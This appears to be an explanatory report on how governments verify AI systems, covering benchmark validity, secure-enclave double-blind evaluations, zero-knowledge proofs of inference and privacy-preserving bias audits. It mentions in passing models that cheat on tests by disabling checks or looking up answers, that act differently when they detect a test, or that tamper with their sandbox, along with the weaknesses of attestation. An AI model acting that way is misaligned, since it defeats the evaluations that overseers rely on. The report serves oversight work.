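# Government use of AI verification tools: pilots, procurement and obstacles to adoption

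## What does it mean for a government to verify an AI system?

Governments buy, use and regulate AI systems that private firms have built, and officials usually cannot look inside them. Verification means checking a firm's claims about such a system with evidence that does not rest on the firm's word. The practice borrows from product testing, accounting and computer security, and is still new. Consistent ways of making AI tests valid, transparent and repeatable "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

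Suppose a benefits office wants a language model to sort claimants' letters into categories such as new claims, changes of address and appeals. The vendor tells the office that the model is safe, that it sorts 94% of letters correctly, and that it has not changed since an outside laboratory tested it in the spring. The office has a login and a PDF of the laboratory's report, and must decide how far to rely on what the vendor says.

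The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, tested Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in 2025, but the decision whether to rely on it remained open afterward. GSA runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can try out models from several firms. Miranda Nazzaro reported for a trade news outlet that GSA runs three evaluations before adding a model. One looks for unsafe output such as hate speech, one scores the model's answers to questions, and one is red-teaming, or trying to make the model fail. GSA's Zach Whitman told FedScoop that the agency hoped to see how well models match what firms have advertised to federal buyers. After Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts, GSA's safety team tried to reproduce the failures in Grok 3 and Grok 4, tested for systematic bias and looked for the cause, FedScoop reported. The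 chief data officer's staff then cleared Grok 4 for use within AI safety limits. Grok was still not on USAi in 2026, largely because of safety concerns, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026).

### The terms

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. If the benefits office feeds 500 old letters to the model and counts the right answers, it has evaluated the model. Verification checks whether a claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firm's figure for the computing power it used in training, which testing the model would not confirm. An evaluation can also help with verification, as the test on the 500 letters provides some evidence for the 94% figure. It provides much weaker evidence that nothing has changed since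 the spring, because two different models can get the same score.

Verification also varies in how much assurance it provides. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading developers. These range from the first, which they regard as the peak of current practice and where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the fourth, where auditors could rule out material deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

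Assurance is the wider work of gathering and communicating evidence that a system is fit for its purpose. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) includes impact assessments, performance tests, bias audits and certification. At the benefits office, assurance would include the letter test and many other checks, such as whether staff can overrule the model and what happens to an appeal that is sorted into the wrong pile.

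Writers disagree about where assurance stops and audit begins. An audit is, broadly, a systematic examination of records, activities and claims by a qualified party. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from accounting. An audit, in their account, looks at outcomes, mostly after a system has gone into use, and tends to be punitive, whereas assurance also examines how people built the system and continues throughout its life. But the audits Brundage and colleagues describe include examining governance records and interviewing staff, which Kim and colleagues would count as assurance. An official who reads "independently audited" in a bid therefore learns little until the vendor explains what the auditor examined.

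Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, service, organisation or person has met objective standards. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains that testing only produces information about whether a product meets its requirements, and somebody must then decide that it does and formally state so. Accreditation is an assessment of the certifiers themselves. In the UK, the national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses whether they are competent and impartial. A certificate would save the benefits office a great deal of work, provided it covered letter-sorting and the version of the system now in use.

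Some of these terms have more than one meaning. In product testing, an "attestation" is the certifier's signed statement. Computer engineers use the word for a signed statement from the hardware that identifies exactly which software is running, and this sense matters most for AI. On DSIT's list, "formal verification" means mathematical proof that a system satisfies a requirement. Researchers also use "verification" for checking compliance with agreements on computing hardware, such as a cap on the computing power used in a training run, but that is a separate subject.

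### What an agency may want checked

Before anyone can check whether the system is "safe", the office has to turn that word into specific statements that could be proved false, such as "the model will not disclose one claimant's details to another". The vendor's other assurances are easier to define precisely, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

A government may want to verify that a deployed model is unchanged from the one a laboratory tested. Providers can serve nominally the same model with materially different capabilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the international group of AI safety institutes. A provider may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money, shorten the text it can take in, or introduce a bug in the serving software,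 and these changes may barely affect total scores. The Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps. This comparison catches gross substitutions, but a hardware attestation tied to a digital fingerprint of the tested model and software would settle the question. Even honest vendors change their systems often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer hold.

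Another question is whether the test happened as the laboratory's report describes. An average score is weak evidence that it did. The Network wants evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, logs of any second model used for grading, and a record of the model version, the provider, the exact test code and every setting. An outsider can use these records to retrace the test and spot familiar faults. One is adjusting the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, which the guide lists among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and reserving the other 20–30% for the final score. Another fault is cheating by the model, which may look up answers online or disable a check it is failing.

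Even detailed logs require the government to trust the vendor that supplies them. Better evidence comes from a party outside the vendor's control who reruns the test, or from hardware that signs the record as the test runs. Neither would reveal earlier runs that went badly and were left out of the evaluation report. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Preregistration helps with this problem by requiring evaluators to write down their plan and have it approved before they use the model.

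The agency can largely find out for itself how the system performs on its own cases. It needs a sample of real letters that the vendor has never seen, correct answers that experienced staff have agreed on, and ideally a measure of how often staff themselves get the answers wrong. Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute. NIST began a programme in summer 2026 that scores volunteers' models on data their developers never see, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* cautions readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. The programme's first three uses are quantum dots, genomics and events in video, which are all very different from the work of a benefits office.

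A bias audit checks whether a system treats groups equally by looking for unfair differences in its data or results, which an overall score can hide. If a test used 900 letters from people writing in their first language and 100 from people writing in their second, and the model sorted 97% of the first group and 67% of the second correctly, its overall score would be exactly the 94% that the vendor advertised. The audit therefore needs error rates for each group, based on enough cases to be reliable. A sample of 100 letters would put the second group's true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 76%. The office also has to know which group each writer belongs to, which it may never have recorded. It must also specify what should be equal, such as error rates or approval rates, because a system can meet one standard and fail the other.

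### A faithful test and a valid one

Someone runs a test faithfully when they use the stated model, questions and scoring, and report the results. Even then, the test may not measure anything that matters, and no log or signature can show whether it does. In an example from Carnahan and Phelps, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but ignores its heating element will not provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety, however carefully the laboratory applies it.

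The benefits office could make the same mistake. Suppose 5% of its letters are appeals, which carry legal deadlines. A model that missed every appeal and got everything else right would score 95%, better than the vendor promised. The office could verify that score exactly and still have a system that causes people to lose their right to a hearing.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Benchmarks, the standard question sets that researchers use to compare language models, often have weak construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For example,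 a benchmark built from an exam that bans calculators contains numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so it will not predict performance on harder numbers. The percentages are only a rough guide, because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper, and because the sample consists of research papers up to 2024, none of them written as a government's purchasing test. Still, vendors quote scores on benchmarks of this kind, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities.

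A test can also measure the right thing in the laboratory but mislead about ordinary use, a failure of what the Network's guide calls external validity. This can happen with language models because they may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and a model may detect this without mentioning it. The best protection is to make test cases look like the office's daily post.

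Validity is not enough without faithfulness. For example, a carefully chosen set of real letters is no longer a useful test once the vendor has seen it and tuned the model to it.

### The public bodies

AI safety institutes, whatever their official names, are government bodies that test advanced models and develop ways of measuring them. The UK set up the first in November 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), and it tests models from firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before and after release. On 14 February 2025, the UK government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, excluded bias from the institute's focus.

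The American institute, part of NIST, started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October 2026, when Reuters reported on its staff in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The newest name fits an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence" across the federal government, which *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes from inside NASA. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological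 and chemical weapons.

Given these remits, neither institute would normally tell a benefits office whether a model can sort its post. The office itself checks that, or a purchasing agency such as GSA, which sets terms with vendors and can refuse to list a product. In March 2026 GSA and the NIST centre agreed to develop clearer and more consistent tests for models on USAi, so that agencies would have results before putting a model into regular use. Private firms also do some of this checking for a fee.

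Statistics offices, such as the US Census Bureau, collect official data under strict confidentiality law, so they have reason to try privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods for computing on data without revealing it to the other parties. Audit offices examine the government's own conduct. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed federal purchases of AI in April 2026, and its report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), recommends that agencies collect lessons from past purchases and apply them to later ones. An audit office might never test the letter-sorting model, but it could ask the benefits office why it believed the vendor.

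### The confidentiality problem

Much of the evidence described above exists, but the people who hold it have good reasons not to share it. Developers keep their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, secret because anyone who copies them can run the model. Evaluators keep their test questions private because a model that has trained on them will score higher than its abilities warrant. The benefits office withholds its letters because they contain names, illnesses and bank details that the law forbids it to share.

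Testing brings these secrets into conflict, because either the office must send its letters to the vendor or the vendor must send its weights to the office. The laboratory risks exposing its questions too, since a vendor that runs the model on its own servers can usually read them. Most outside evaluators today have only what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, which means they can send questions and see answers but have no access to the weights.

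Some firms have less principled reasons for their reluctance. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists commercial confidentiality, a preference for getting the product out and unawareness of the risks among the reasons firms withhold information from assessors. Other firms fear that sharing too much will weaken their security. Publishing everything could also be dangerous. Developers already withhold details of how a model might help with chemical or biological weapons, because those details could help someone build one.

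The traditional solution is an intermediary that both sides trust. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a few members of an audit team could read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. In its AITE programme, NIST acts as the intermediary, receiving both the models and the test data and protecting them as controlled government information. The programme relies on developers handing over their models voluntarily, and the firms with the most valuable models have the most to lose by doing so. Engineers have therefore tried to replace the intermediary with a machine by running the model and the test data together inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's operator cannot read.

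## Can an evaluator test a secret model with secret questions?

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) use set notation to describe the conflict between a developer's secret weights and an evaluator's secret questions. Pₘ is the information the model owner wants to keep private, and Rₑ is the information the evaluator needs from the owner. Pₑ is the information the evaluator wants to keep private, and Rₘ is the information the owner needs from the evaluator. The two parties have a mutual privacy problem when each needs something the other wants to keep private, so that Pₘ ∩ Rₑ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ are both non-empty. In an ordinary test over the internet, the questions belong to Pₑ ∩ Rₘ because the developer's servers have to read them to answer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements handle this problem badly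 and neglect the evaluator's secrets most.

A secure enclave lets the evaluator get the model's answers without holding its weights, and lets the developer run the questions without being able to read them.

### How a secure enclave works

When a customer rents a computer in a data centre, the machine's owner can read whatever is on it. The owner can also run a different program from the one the customer ordered and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave guards against both risks.

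The protection starts in the factory, where chip makers such as Intel and AMD burn unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The maker publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so an outsider can tell a genuine chip's signature from an imitation. The rest of the protection depends on the numbers staying secret. If they leak, or if the maker mishandles the keys it uses to issue certificates, a signature no longer proves that a message came from a genuine chip.

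When an enclave starts, the chip generates a second, temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. No software, including the cloud provider's, can read this key, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. A technician who copied the memory or the disk should therefore find only scrambled data.

To guard against a substituted program, the machine measures its own software as it starts. Each layer takes a hash of the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The machine signs the list of hashes with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. This signed report, called the attestation, also contains a public key that the enclave created at start-up, which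 ties the user's encrypted connection to that enclave.

The user checks the report before sending any data. She traces the signature back to the chip maker's certificate and looks for a random number she supplied, which shows that nobody is replaying an old report. Then she compares each measurement with the value she expects, and sends nothing if any differs.

She also needs a trustworthy source for the expected values. A measurement on its own shows only that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software. To find out which, somebody has to build the software from its public source code and get a bit-for-bit identical copy with the same hash, which is called a reproducible build. The user can do this herself or rely on someone else, and one honest outsider who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. Nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, such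 as the processor's microcode, because their source is closed. Users have to trust Intel or AMD for those layers, although every customer gets the same version, which makes it hard for a cloud operator to target a single customer.

A valid attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. If the enclave's operating system accepts remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in and change the code after the chip signed the report. Builders therefore remove remote login, keyboard and screen access, and restrict what applications can send out. They can still make mistakes. An audit of WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service found 28 issues, eight of them severe enough to let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). One of the auditors' lessons was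 never to trust data that the measurement does not cover.

### The seven steps of a double-blind evaluation

An enclave by itself protects one customer from the owner of the machine, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could agree on a short public program that takes in two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. Each would send in a balance only after checking that the enclave was running exactly that program.

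An AI evaluation is harder because parts of the program are secret too. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, contains trade secrets, and the evaluator may not want to reveal how it scores the answers. The procedure that Trask and colleagues propose relies on PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined, which statistics offices have also tried. It has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code, and the two confirm that they want to go ahead.
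2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed report and check it.
4. If their code has to fit closely together, each can supply a fake version of its model or questions, which the other uses to develop and debug its own code. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
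5. Both upload their real assets and their code, with secret passages blacked out if they wish.
6. Each side reads the other's redacted code and approves or rejects it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the evaluation and releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

The code blacked out in the sixth step could include a passage that copies the questions and sends them back to the model's owner. Trask and colleagues answer that even the most secret program consists of elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, which are in public libraries and reveal nothing secret. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages use only library functions from an allow-list of those that cannot send data over a network. The evaluator then knows that the hidden passages cannot send the questions anywhere, even though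 it cannot read them. The evaluator can hide its own scoring code in the same way.

The reviewers still have to consider the result, because it leaves the enclave. A scoring script that returned the model's weights as its "result" would run on genuine hardware with a valid attestation, so only a person who read the script carefully would stop it.

### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined first tried the approach across two organisations in 2024, with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The test used a public model and public data, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old language model, stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, stood in for UK AISI's confidential data.

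The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. The H100 was the first graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models) to support this sort of protection. UK AISI and Anthropic each set up a cluster of servers to hold its own asset and a mock version. A researcher wrote the evaluation using the mocks, both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and the real assets were sent to the enclave over an encrypted channel. Only the researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down.

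Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The participants spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the machines to transfer the assets, run the test and return the result. Their own work took the other 26 minutes and 52 seconds, or about 96% of the time.

That percentage is a poor forecast for a real evaluation. Five questions to a tiny model need almost no computing, whereas a full benchmark on a large model could run for hours. Reviewers would also need more time, because they would have real trade secrets to worry about. The 28 minutes were counted from when everybody was already on a call. Trask and colleagues had planned to judge the method partly by how long each organisation took to get internal approvals, but they did not report this.

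Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give a much looser figure of under two hours for the evaluation once the model and data were in the enclave. They also point out that Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and that the outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture. In their view, the exercise did establish that a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce joint control over a test.

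Beers and Toner went further and concluded that the foundational research problems were solved, and that developers could no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside scrutiny. That was premature in 2025, when no developer had yet put a secret model into such an enclave alongside someone else's secret questions. Their other conclusion, that a developer can still refuse to be tested, has held up better. The model's owner could veto any question in every deployment they studied, and they suggest legislation as a backstop.

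### The 2026 pilots

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two evaluations in which both sides had secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes them as the first double-blind tests of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google does not publish.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran one of the tests. It used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from a reserve in AILuminate, a safety benchmark produced by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's outputs and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran the other test with its own private prompts,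 which were meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

Trask and colleagues report that the AVERI test ran on a single virtual machine in Google's cloud, with Intel memory encryption and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The machine ran PySyft along with NVIDIA's attestation tools and Google's software for serving Gemini. When the enclave started, Google streamed the weights into it. The published account of Singapore's test gives little detail beyond the model and the subject of the prompts.

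Neither the technical report nor the announcements from Google DeepMind and OpenMined give the model's scores, the number of prompts, the cost or the duration. The report gives the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. It states that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing load, but it takes that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post and gives no measurement from the pilots. An official reading these documents would learn that the system can run with a real model and real questions, but would not learn how safe Gemini is.

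The pilots were still a clear advance on the 2024 test. OpenMined acknowledges that the earlier test never reached the central milestone of two organisations trusting an enclave with their actual secrets. Google, AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute did so in 2026. Trask and colleagues hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as easy as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser, but they report that legal agreements and code review now slow such evaluations far more than computing does.

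### What the evaluators still had to take on trust

The AVERI test did not follow the seven steps exactly. Gemini's software uses proprietary functions that do not exist in any open library, and the team judged that rewriting it would be too large a job. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all the code, and syft-restrict could not check all of it against an allow-list. Trask and colleagues disclose this and say that AVERI knew and accepted it. The allow-list stops hidden code from leaking the questions, so for the uninspected part AVERI had to rely on the enclave's other restrictions and on Google.

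Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the process that produces the measurements from the code. But that process uses private signing keys, so outsiders cannot build an identical copy and compare hashes.

Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, and Google owned the model and the data centre and supplied the operating system. Enclaves are usually described as protecting a customer unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In these pilots, the cloud provider was also the company from which the evaluators were hiding their questions. The 2024 test used Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither side.

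How much this matters depends on what the evaluator fears. A common worry is that test questions will accidentally end up in a company's logs and then in the training data of its next model. The enclave protects against such an accident better than a promise not to keep logs, because the questions never pass through the developer's ordinary systems in readable form. An evaluator who suspected the developer of deliberate cheating would have much less reason to be satisfied.

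Attacks on enclave hardware published in 2025 and 2026 support the same conclusion. An attestation is only as trustworthy as the keys inside the chip are secret, and an attacker who obtained those keys could vouch for an enclave that did not exist. People with physical access to the machine are best placed to attempt this. NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" among the threats it does not cover, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A government concerned about a serious adversary should therefore consider who owns the building, who can open the server, and whether the chip's firmware is up to date. A user can refuse any enclave whose firmware is older than a chosen version, which helps once the maker has fixed a flaw.

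Independent inspection could close some of these gaps, but it takes considerable work. NCC Group (2025) used ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Private AI Compute, a different Google system for running AI privately, and still excluded the underlying confidential-computing platform.

Model size is another limit. The pilots used one GPU, and Trask and colleagues note that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model would need 13 GPUs of the kind used in the AVERI test, not counting working memory. The GPUs would have to exchange data over encrypted links, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of this traffic could reveal something about the model. Researchers would need to study that risk before a developer put its largest model into such a cluster.

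Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain very capable models during dangerous tests. They suggest that if a model tampered with its weights or its sandbox, the measurements would no longer match and the machine would halt. This does not fit easily with their own description of the technology, in which the machine measures software as it loads and an administrator with remote access could alter it afterwards. An enclave would need to measure itself continuously to detect tampering by a running model.

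A more immediate extension would let evaluators look inside the model. Bucknall and colleagues list several things an evaluator may need besides the model's answers, including its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and a version without safety training. Developers rarely want to release these. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has designed an enclave in which an auditor could record activations or alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, while controls restrict and monitor what leaves the enclave. Tinfoil (2026) describes the design in a June post. The company's platform hosts the design, so it has an interest in the design's success.

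### Mathematical proof instead of trusted hardware

Cryptographers are developing a way to check a model's output without trusting a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights W without listing them. When the developer later returns an output y for a prompt x, it attaches a proof that y = F(W, x, r), where F is the exact procedure for running the model and r is the random seed, if the model uses one. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or rerunning the model. A proof that reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

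Such a proof would show a benefits office that its answers came from the committed model and not a cheaper substitute, but it would not show that the model is any good. It would also leave the evaluator's questions exposed, because the developer has to read a prompt to answer it and prove the answer. An evaluator with secret questions would still need an enclave or a trusted intermediary.

Until recently, proofs took too much computation to be practical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that even the smallest version of GPT-2 needed about 104 seconds for 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a conventional processor.

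Costs have since dropped sharply. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the computation of 4,096 tokens by Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. That is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens themselves, and costs 6.4 cents at public prices. Proofs for all 500 of the benefits office's test letters would cost $32 and take one GPU about 13 hours, if each letter and its answer together fitted into 4,096 tokens. Checking a proof takes an ordinary processor core 19 to 56 seconds, depending on the model. The proofs are large, at 106 to 477 megabytes each.

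Sable is not yet suitable for a secret model. Each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them. He therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models, where an auditor could use it to check that a hosting company is running the model it advertises.

The proof also covers a slightly altered version of the model rather than the original. Language models normally use arithmetic whose rounding varies with the hardware and the number of requests the server is handling at once, but a proof needs one exact answer. Solberg therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. The converted Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On two newer Qwen models, the conversion lowered scores by less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school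 mathematics. An agency relying on these proofs would have to test the converted model, because that is the one the vendor would serve.

Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026, does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion per token. On a single H100, it handles about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens each, so a batch takes just under four minutes. By default, each proof covers only the most likely next token after the passage. An optional setting covers every token in a reply but applies a looser check. FlashProve does not check random sampling, which many services use to vary their answers, and it would accept a reply that the provider had cut short.

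Other methods are faster but provide weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the developer commit to every intermediate value in a run, then reveal only those along a randomly chosen path through the network. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12. A single check can miss a substitution, but a vendor that cheated regularly would be increasingly likely to get caught, which may be enough when a contract carries penalties.

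*AViD Workshop 2026* reports on a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois about work that has narrowed the gap over two years, and calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. FlashProve and Sable make that forecast look reasonable, although both used models with public weights.

### Government research programmes

The American and British governments have both started work on these tools. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), published on 27 March, announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the US testing centre, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two will use PySyft and its successors to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI's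 effects, such as how much it raises workers' productivity. Such measurements go beyond the safety questions in the Gemini pilots and could matter more to an ordinary agency, which often may not share its most useful test data. The announcement sets out aims but names no model, data set or deadline.

The British programme is mainly about protecting models from theft and tampering. DSIT, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre run it jointly. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), published on 29 January, asked companies and researchers for information on eight possible areas of work, several of which correspond to weaknesses in the double-blind pilots. One is attestation that covers model weights and the components of AI agents as well as conventional software, and another is confidential computing that leaks less through side channels such as timing. A third would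 let an outsider verify that a system is running exactly the approved weights. The seven steps do not establish this for the model a developer sells.

The call closed on 28 February 2026 and offered no funding or contracts. The government said it would use the replies to plan technical pilots in a controlled environment. It also asked respondents how they would prove that their proposals worked.

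## What have statistics offices tried?

To audit the benefits office's model for bias, an auditor needs to know each claimant's demographic group, which the office may not have on record. A statistics office often has this information from a census or survey. In *Official Statistics for Responsible AI*, Lazovich, Walton and colleagues (2024) argued that American statistics agencies should use their data and their access to households to help others check AI systems. They worked at xD, an emerging-technology team inside the US Census Bureau, but were giving their personal views.

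The Census Bureau cannot simply send the benefits office a list of claimants with their ethnicities. Mitchell (2024) sets out the rules in *A New Model for International, Privacy-Preserving Data Science*. Title 13 of the US Code, which bureau employees swear to uphold, forbids the bureau to publish private information and forbids any agency or court to use a person's answers against them. Title 26 adds restrictions on tax records from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). To see confidential records, outside researchers need a special sworn status, which the bureau does not always grant, and have to work in one of 33 secure centres. Foreign bodies usually need a data-sharing agreement, and export controls often apply as well.

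### Accuracy without the list

xD built a demonstration of a way around this problem and described it in xD's *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025), published in January. It relies on Private Join and Compute, a protocol that Google developed to measure advertising. Google knows who saw an advertisement, the shop knows who bought something, and neither wants to show the other its list. The protocol tells both of them how many people are on both lists, and tells the shop how much those people spent in total.

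xD replaced the spending with a column of ones and zeros. In the benefits office's case, a claimant would get a 1 if the model sorted her letter correctly and a 0 if it did not. The Census Bureau would supply a list of people in one demographic group. Both sides would learn N, the number of people on both lists, and the benefits office would also learn K, the sum of the column for those people. The model's accuracy for the group is then K/N. The office would repeat the run for each group.

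*On Deploying Secure Computing*, by Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, explains that the matching works by double encryption. Each side encrypts its identifiers with a secret key and passes them to the other side, which encrypts them again with its own key. The order of the keys makes no difference, E_a(E_b(x)) = E_b(E_a(x)), so a person on both lists ends up as the same string. Shuffling the strings hides whose they are. The benefits office also encrypts its ones and zeros with a method that lets somebody add encrypted numbers without reading them. The Census Bureau adds the values for matching strings and returns the encrypted total, which only the benefits office can decrypt.

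Suppose 650 of the office's claimants appear in the Census Bureau's records, 400 in one group and 250 in another. Without revealing anyone's census answers, the protocol gives the office N = 400 and K = 340 for the larger group, an accuracy of 85%, and N = 250 and K = 235 for the smaller group, an accuracy of 94%. The gap of nine percentage points is too large to put down to chance, since the margin of error for samples of this size is about 4.6 points.

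Google's version of the calculation took 74 seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent on lists of 100,000 people. Google was running it about 1,000 times a day with each partner.

The older alternative is to release demographic data with random errors, or noise, added to protect individuals. Walton and Lazovich (2024) of xD compared this approach with Private Join and Compute in *Enabling Third-Party Audits of Algorithmic Systems with Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, using a toy model that predicted whether people had jobs. Adding noise provided a privacy guarantee but made the fairness figures less certain. Private Join and Compute gave exact figures but needed more computing, and Walton and Lazovich acknowledged that it was open to privacy attacks.

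### What exact answers give away

One such attack needs only subtraction. The benefits office runs the check, gets 340 correct out of 400, then removes one claimant from its list and runs the check again. The result falls to 339 out of 399 if she belongs to the group and stays at 340 out of 400 if she does not. The office already knew that the model had sorted her letter correctly, so it learns nothing from the change in K. But the change in N reveals something she told the Census Bureau in confidence, a disclosure that Title 13 exists to prevent.

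Information can also leak in the other direction. Ion and colleagues describe a reversed version in which the party without the values receives the sum. The Census Bureau could then drop the claimant from its own list, see the total fall from 340 to 339, and learn that the model got her letter right.

Each side can see the length of the other's list, so the bureau might notice that a name was missing. The office could prevent this by replacing the name with a made-up identifier.

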